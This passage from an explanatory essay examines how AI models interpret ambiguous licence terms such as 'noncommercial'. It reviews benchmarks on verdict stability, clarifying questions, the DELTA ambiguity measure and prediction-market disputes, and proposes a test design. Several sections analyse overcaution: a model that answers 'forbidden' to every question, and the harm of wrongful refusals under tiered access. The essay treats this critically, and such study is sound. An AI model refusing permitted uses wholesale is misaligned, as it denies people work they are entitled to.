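In a 2015 discussion about the word "non-commercial", McRoberts, who worked at the BBC, was wary of adding broad, poorly defined terms to a web vocabulary for rights. He preferred concrete definitions that work in a particular context. DUO comes closer to that because its users all work with the same kind of data and have a committee to ask.

Even a precise code doesn't help if it is missing or wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets used to train language models and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates of more than 50%. An AI model that relies on a hosting page's label will therefore often apply the wrong rule, even if it reads the label correctly. It should look for the original licence and tell the user if it can't find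 one.

### Checking the person instead

A rule-giver can also check who is asking instead of judging each use. Suppose an AI company offers two versions of the same model. Anyone can use the public version, which has strong safeguards around cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for a restricted version with fewer safeguards. The company then does most of its judging once, when an organisation applies, rather than in every conversation where somebody claims to be doing research.

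This makes sense when misuse is very harmful and claims are easy to make. Suppose 100 people want help writing exploits, 90 for good reasons and 10 to cause harm. Checking their employers would let through 60 of the 90 and one of the 10. As in the earlier examples, each wrongful refusal does 1 unit of harm. If each wrongful use does 40, the total harm is 400 (10 × 40) if the model helps everyone, 90 if it refuses everyone, and 70 (40 + 30) if it uses the check.

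With these invented numbers, the check is the best policy when a wrongful use is between about 3 and 60 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Refusing everyone is better above that range, and trusting people is better below it, as with the birdsong recordings.

The calculation adds up the harm without accounting for who suffers it. All 30 wrongful refusals fall on people with good reasons and no suitable employer, such as the stranger who is teaching herself to write exploits. Access to biomedical data has the same problem. *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research* explains that the American programme All of Us requires a researcher's institution to sign an agreement. On most of the platforms in that study, an official at the institution also reviews each request before the committee does. Someone who works alone has no institution to sign the agreement or review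 the request. The loss is smaller when people who can't get the restricted version of a model can still use the public one for most purposes.

Checking the person returns to the user test and has the same weakness, because a respectable employer doesn't guarantee a permitted purpose. *Simplifying research access to genomics and health data with Library Cards*, which proposes a standard way to identify researchers, requires a system to confirm that the user is legitimate and then decide separately whether the request is compatible with the restrictions on the data. An employee of a verified hospital could still ask the restricted model for something unrelated to medicine, so the model still has to check what people ask for.

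Rahimzadeh and colleagues want software to handle routine requests so that committees have time for difficult ones, and they specifically mention citizen scientists without an institution behind them. An AI company could treat outsiders more fairly by doing the same with applications for a restricted model. It could approve well-known laboratories quickly and have a person read applications from individuals, who might offer published work or a colleague's recommendation in place of an employer's name.

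## How can an interpretive convention be tested?

A photographer who publishes rulings on doubtful cases, or an operator who tells a model to resolve doubt in the user's favour, will want to know whether it helped. That depends on what they measure, and there are at least five candidates:

1. Agreement between models: do different models reach the same verdict on the same use?
2. Stability: does one model keep its verdict when someone rewords the question or the rule without changing the meaning?
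3. Match with the rule-giver's intent: does the model allow what the rule-giver meant to allow?
4. Match with the spread of human answers: does the model know which uses divide people, and how they divide?
5. Useful questions: does the model ask when the answer would change its verdict, and otherwise get on with the job?

Most existing studies measure agreement or stability, which are the easiest to measure because nobody has to know the right answer. But a model can score perfectly on both and still give useless answers. For example, if a model answers "forbidden" to every question about the noncommercial term, copies of it will always agree with each other, and no rewording will change the answer. If a photographer would allow 70 of 100 proposed uses, the model matches her only on the other 30. Even those 30 verdicts are useless, because the model would have given the same answer whatever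 the facts were.

In Purushothama and colleagues' insurance study, an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model was one of three models whose verdict never changed from case to case under the plainest wording. Other wordings did change its answers, and all nine wordings produced the same verdict in only three cases. A model's answers can therefore vary with the phrasing even when they don't vary with the facts.

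### Changes that should matter and changes that shouldn't

To catch a model like that, a test must include some changes that should alter the verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) separates these from changes that should not. In one of its cases, an AI agent tries to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the site's terms. A Claude Haiku model plainly erred by judging this unsafe when the policy used the words "must not" but safe when it used "is prohibited from". In another case, an agent helps to write a marketing email that is close to deceptive. GPT-5.4 mini judged this unsafe under a strict policy and safe under a lenient one, as a good reader of the two policies might.

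The same idea works with facts. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) uses 8,000 short criminal cases in Chinese to test whether a model changes its legal prediction after edits that should affect it and keeps it after edits that shouldn't. A model that always answers "forbidden" would fail every test in which the answer should change, though it would pass all the others.

Instability isn't always a sign of bad reasoning, though. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) put 500 legal questions repeatedly to three models of the GPT-4o generation. Depending on the model, between 10.6% and 50.4% of the questions got different answers. A legal expert then read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. Only 24 questions made all three models unstable, compared with about 12 if the models' instability had been unrelated, so most of the instability was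 peculiar to one model and can't be explained by hard questions alone.

Checking whether a model matches the spread of human answers takes two measurements. Suppose eight in ten people think the wildlife charity's £3 booklet is commercial, and a model predicts that two in ten will. The model is right that people split 80–20, but wrong about which answer most people give. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) therefore checks both whether a model can tell which cases divide people and whether its predicted shares are close to the real ones.

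### Is the question worth asking?

A model that asks about everything will eventually ask the right question. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, use a score that penalises this. They removed or muddled three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave the models a way to ask for them. Recall is the share of the gaps that the model's questions resolve, and precision is the share of its questions that address a gap. The score, Ask-F1, combines them:

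Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a model asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps, its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8% and its F1 score is 14.5%.

The early 2026 models failed in different ways. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 resolved 22.7% of the gaps, and 54.3% of its questions were relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 59.2% of the gaps, but only 35.6% of its questions were relevant. An adviser like GPT-5.4 would tend to guess what the photographer meant, while one like Gemini would ask her too many irrelevant questions.

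In those tasks, a model had to fill every gap to succeed, but in questions about licences, many missing facts would not change the verdict. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which missing facts matter. In its 43 planning tasks, a real or simulated person holds facts that the model lacks. Some of these facts change the best plan, and the team pairs them with "twins" that sound just as important but don't change it. In a task about planning rides, for example, the best plan depends on one vehicle's 10:00 return deadline but not on another's 10:40 deadline.

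The team measures how much a fact matters by its regret. Take the plan whose worst outcome is least bad when nobody knows whether the fact holds. The loss in that worst outcome is the regret:

regret = min over plans of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't).

The same calculation works for the booklet. Suppose again that a wrongful use does 4 units of harm and a wrongful refusal does 1, and the model doesn't know whether the photographer objects to sales at cost. Refusing is the safer choice because it risks only 1 unit of harm, so the regret is 1. If the missing fact is whether the booklet has 24 pages or 32, the best choice is the same either way and the regret is 0. Regret ignores how likely each answer is, but *Value of Information* (2026) takes likelihood into account, as the earlier calculation about asking the photographer did.

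Four leading models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of those that didn't. They were therefore only slightly better at choosing questions than a model that asks without considering whether the answer would change its plan.

Tang and colleagues also found that simulated users are more helpful than real people. When a model proposed a wrong plan, an ordinary simulated user failed to mention the fact that would correct it 7% of the time, compared with 43% for real people. A test that relied on a simulated photographer would therefore overstate how well asking works.

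### DELTA, a measure of how far readers disagree

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) introduces DELTA, a way to compare wordings by how much readers disagree about what they allow, rather than by how vague they sound. It requires several policies on the same subject, a set of cases to which they might apply, and a group of raters.

For each policy and case, each rater answers whether the policy permits the case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. The two answers should be opposites unless the policy doesn't address the case. In the paper's example, a rule bars students from using AI for their homework, and a student uses AI to quiz herself on the course. A rater may feel that the rule neither permits nor prohibits this. The licence in the FedEx case, which didn't mention outside copy shops, could produce the same pair of answers.

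If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the rater's judgment is

x = (permits + (1 − prohibits)) / 2.

So *x* is 1 for a rater who thinks the policy permits the use, 0 for one who thinks it prohibits the use, and 0.5 for one who answers "yes" to both questions or "no" to both. If x̄ is the average over all raters, the score for the case is

4x̄(1 − x̄).

The formula doubles the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from the panel conflict. If we treat each *x* as the chance that a rater would rule "permitted", the chance of conflict is 2x̄(1 − x̄). This is never more than a half, so doubling it gives a scale from 0 to 1. A policy's DELTA score is the average of the doubled values over all the cases.

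Suppose ten raters consider the charity's booklet. Seven have decided that the licence permits it and three that the licence prohibits it. The average is 0.7, so the score is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84. If all ten are instead undecided and all answer 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the score is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.0, the highest possible, even though they gave identical answers.

To distinguish these situations, Dong and colleagues split the score in two:

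4x̄(1 − x̄) = (4/ℓ) Σ x(1 − x) + 4s²,

where ℓ is the number of raters and s² is the variance of their judgments. The first part measures the raters' own indecision, and the second measures disagreement between them.

| Ten raters | Average | Own indecision | Disagreement between raters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven permit, three prohibit | 0.7 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Five permit, five prohibit | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
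| All ten undecided | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Six permit, four undecided | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The split helps people who draft licences. If raters are undecided, the licence probably needs a sentence about the case. If they are confident but disagree, they are reading the same words differently, and the licensor has to choose a reading. The entropy measure that He and colleagues used can't make this distinction, because it treats every verdict as a definite yes or no.

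A DELTA score is useful only for comparing policies that the same kind of raters have applied to the same cases, because a licensor could lower the score by adding easy cases.

### Can simulated raters stand in for people?

Human judgments take time and money, so Dong and colleagues also built a version of DELTA that uses language models instead of people. GPT-5 generates the cases and descriptions of simulated raters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answers in the role of each one.

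Dong and colleagues compared simulated raters with people on 20 university speech policies, which the team wrote, and 20 real campus controversies. About 300 people each applied two policies to all 20 cases, so each policy had 30 raters, split evenly between Republicans, Democrats and independents. The team then ranked the policies by ambiguity, once using the people's answers and once using the simulated ones. The Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if there is no relation, was 0.48, which the team describes as moderate. The alternatives did worse. A score for how concrete the words are showed little relation to the human ranking, and asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy is showed only a weak one.

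The two groups of raters had slightly different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers asked the human raters to apply each policy "like a referee applying the rules of a game" and to ignore their own views. The simulated raters answered from their character's point of view.

In a second test, the team wrote 20 policies designed to produce wrong ambiguity scores, modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Ten sounded vague but were meant to produce agreement about cases, and ten sounded precise but depended on a disputed term. DELTA ranked the ten agreed policies as the least ambiguous, whereas models that rated ambiguity directly put the policies in nearly the reverse order. This shows that precise-sounding wording can distort direct ratings. The result is weaker evidence for DELTA, because the researchers had written each camp's understanding of the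 disputed terms into the descriptions of the simulated raters, and so had supplied the disagreement that DELTA detected.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether vague wording helps people with different aims to agree, as it is supposed to do in treaties and might do in the NC term. They scored the ambiguity of proposals from four online consultations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Ambiguous proposals did not win more support across the two opposing camps in any of the four. They also scored 612 statements that an AI system had drafted as common ground for British discussion groups. In groups that had started out divided, fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements and more were neutral or slightly in favour, while the number who disagreed hardly changed. Vagueness therefore seems to have weakened support without reducing opposition.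 However, nobody in these debates was choosing a licence, and simulated raters produced all the ambiguity scores.

One of the raters GPT-5 invented for the British debate about prisons was a homeowner in Oakland County, Michigan, because the prompt hadn't mentioned Britain. The team also chose a model that doesn't reason before it answers, since reasoning tends to remove the differences between raters. The amount of disagreement therefore depends partly on which model simulates the raters. The simulation's ranking of the speech policies with only ten cases and ten raters had a correlation of 0.87 with its own full ranking, but that shows only that the simulation is internally consistent. A licensor could reasonably use simulated raters to discard the worst of a dozen draft wordings, but should ask people about the rest.

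### Predicting real disputes

Raters in a study have nothing at stake, unlike the people whose disputes Hall and Paschal examined in *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* (Free Systems, 2026). These people had bet on events in prediction markets, where each contract has a written rule for deciding who won. Hall and Paschal collected 10,000 of these rules from two markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, with records of which contracts ended in a dispute. GPT-4.1 scored each rule from 0 (clear) to 3 (severely ambiguous) on ten possible faults, and a statistical model used the scores to predict disputes.

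Given a disputed contract and an undisputed one, the statistical model identified the disputed one about three times in four. Contracts with the worst grade were 3.4 times as likely to be disputed as those with the best. Three faults stood out: a vague central question, doubt about which person or organisation counted, and no named source for settling the answer. A bare "noncommercial use only" has three similar faults: it leaves open what makes a use commercial, whose use it is and who decides.

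Hall and Paschal caution that GPT-4.1 may have already known about some of the disputes, and that events that are hard to judge may also be hard to write rules for, in which case clearer wording wouldn't prevent the dispute. They haven't yet tested whether rewriting a contract helps. They also found that when their instructions to GPT-4.1 listed example institutions, such as FIFA and the Grammys, the model focused on those and failed to recognise similar ones. Adding examples to a licence could cause the same problem, so it is worth checking for.

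Disputes would be a poor measure of how well the NC term works, because they are rare and people in doubt may avoid the material.

### Misreading or judgment?

When a model and a licensor disagree, the model may have misread the rule, or the rule may have left room for judgment. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) distinguish these cases in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. They took pairs of chatbot replies in which people had chosen the better one, and had GPT-4o decide which reply, if either, each of 21 written principles favoured. If at least one principle favours a reply and none opposes it, the principles are in consensus. If two principles favour different replies, they conflict. If none favours either reply, they are indifferent. The person choosing has discretion only when the principles conflict or are indifferent.

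People went against the consensus in 28.9% of such choices in a dataset from Anthropic and 14.4% in one from Peking University. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary discretion. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) would instead call it misreading or ignoring the text. Both descriptions seem harsh, because neither dataset came with these 21 principles, so the people may have been applying different ones. GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but it had also decided what the consensus was, so that figure shows little more than consistency with itself.

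The method is more useful where principles conflict. Buyl and colleagues count how often someone sides with one principle over another, and use the counts to rank the principles by priority. They compare two rankings by the share of principle pairs that appear in opposite orders. GPT-4o's ranking differed from the human ranking in Anthropic's dataset on 35.1% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on 36.6% and DeepSeek-V3's on 52.8%. A random ranking would differ on about 50%.

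A similar count could reveal a model's unstated convention. The payment test and a test based on profit give different answers for the charity's booklet and for any other sale at cost. If a model's answers match the payment test in nine out of ten such cases, it is following a rule that the licensor never gave it.

### A proposed test for "noncommercial"

Nobody appears to have tested conventions for reading "noncommercial" against all five measures. The design proposed below combines parts of these studies, and its sizes and thresholds are suggestions.

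The test starts with 30 short stories about reusing NC material, including the six test cases and the charity's booklet. Each story has five versions: the original, three that each change one fact (who pays, what the use is for, or when a commercial plan appears), and a decoy that changes a fact that only sounds relevant. That makes 150 cases. The table gives examples from different stories.

| Fact changed | Original | Changed version | Expected effect under the NC term |
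|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | A research council funds a laboratory's study | A company funds it on the same conditions | Little or none |
| Purpose | A blogger uses a photograph to illustrate her bird diary | She uses it to advertise her paid birdwatching tours | Permitted becomes forbidden |
| Timing | A laboratory first thinks of a patent a year after its experiment | It plans the patent before the experiment | Permitted becomes doubtful |
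| Decoy | The blogger's day job is at a hospital | Her day job is at a bank | None |

A model that reverses its verdict when the payer changes is probably applying a payment test, whatever reasons it gives. To prevent developers from training models on all the stories, the researchers should keep some of them private, as Trinh and colleagues do with a third of their tasks.

Models and people would read every case under four wordings: the bare phrase "noncommercial use only", the same phrase with ten published rulings, the Creative Commons definition, and a ban on commercial purposes "whoever the user is". This gives 600 combinations of case and wording. At least five models from different developers would judge them, first with no convention and then with each of the six conventions. Some runs would repeat a question exactly, and others would reword it.

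The researchers would also test each model on the cases in all four roles. As an adviser, the model answers a question from the charity, and as an agent, it has the tools to order the booklets. As a gatekeeper, it works under an operator's instruction, and as a judge, it reads a record of what the charity did. The researchers should score the agent on whether it places the order, stops or writes to the photographer, because a model may not do what it recommends.

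The answers a test permits can change its result. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked values in the abstract with how they chose between them in concrete dilemmas. When one large Llama model had to pick a side every time, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions. When models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because the rankings excluded neutral answers and few definite choices remained. A test of conventions should allow "unclear" in every role and count it as a result.

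To measure whether models ask useful questions, some runs would leave out both the decisive fact and the decoy. A model's score would be the share of decisive facts it asks about, minus the share of decoys it asks about. Real people should answer at least some of the questions, because people leave things out of their answers.

### Whose verdicts count?

To measure the spread of human answers, members of the public would answer DELTA's paired questions after being told to act as a referee. Thirty raters for each of the 600 combinations makes 18,000 judgments. Dong and colleagues' participants each made 40 judgments in about 18 minutes for $6, so at that rate the test would need 450 people and $2,700, plus recruitment fees. No one should see two versions of the same story, because they may guess which fact is supposed to matter.

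The rule-givers' verdicts would come from about 100 people who have put an NC licence on their own work. For each case, they would say whether they meant their licence to allow the use and, separately, whether they would mind it, because the 2009 survey suggests that people confuse the two. Each licensor would also write a short profile explaining what they sell and why they chose the licence. Without this, a model could not fairly be expected to predict what a particular licensor wants. For the gatekeeper role, developers who have written such restrictions for their own products should answer instead.

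Licensors will disagree. If 60 of the 100 meant to allow sales at cost and 40 didn't, a model that gives everyone the same verdict can match at most 60 of them. The test should compare the model's score with that limit and check whether the profiles help it exceed it.

### Weighing the errors

The weights from the earlier examples are a reasonable start. They count the worse mistake as 4, the milder one as 1, and a question or a referral to a person as 0.1. The worse mistake is a wrongful use when the model is helping, and a false finding of a violation when it is judging.

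The table applies these weights to 100 uses, 70 of which the licensor meant to allow, on the assumption that every question or referral produces the right answer.

| What the model does | Harm when helping | Harm when judging |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "forbidden" | 70 | 280 |
| Always answers "permitted" | 120 | 30 |
| Always asks or refers | 10 | 10 |
| Decides 80 clear uses correctly and asks about or refers the other 20 | 2 | 2 |

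All four models are perfectly consistent. The one that always asks does well only because each question counts as very little harm. If each question counted as 1 unit, perhaps because licensors take a month to reply, it would do 100 units of harm, more than the model that refuses everything. The researchers should therefore publish results for several sets of weights, so that a licensor who cares more about wrongful refusals can see whether a different convention would suit her.

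### What would count against a convention?

The researchers should decide this before they collect any data. Otherwise almost any convention will look good on one of the five measures. Any of these results should count against it:

- The convention does as much weighted harm as always answering "forbidden" or always answering "permitted", whichever of the two is better in that role.
- Its advantage over having no convention is no larger than the difference between two identical runs of the same model.
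- Verdicts change as often with the decoys as with the purpose of the use.
- Models get more than one in 50 of the settled cases wrong, where a settled case is one that at least 95% of the public and of the licensors decide the same way.
- Models agree with each other more but match the licensors less. The convention has then made the rule clearer by changing it.

If a convention improves results with only one model, the gain is harder to interpret. Clifford and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate a list of principles together with whatever applies it, and the same is true of a convention. A licensor who can't control which model people use should therefore discount such a gain. An operator who has already chosen that model can rely on the gain until the developer replaces the model.

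A convention does not have to work in every role. If resolving doubt against the licensor reduces harm when a model judges past uses but increases it when an agent places orders, an operator can include the instruction in the judging model's prompt and leave it out of the agent's.
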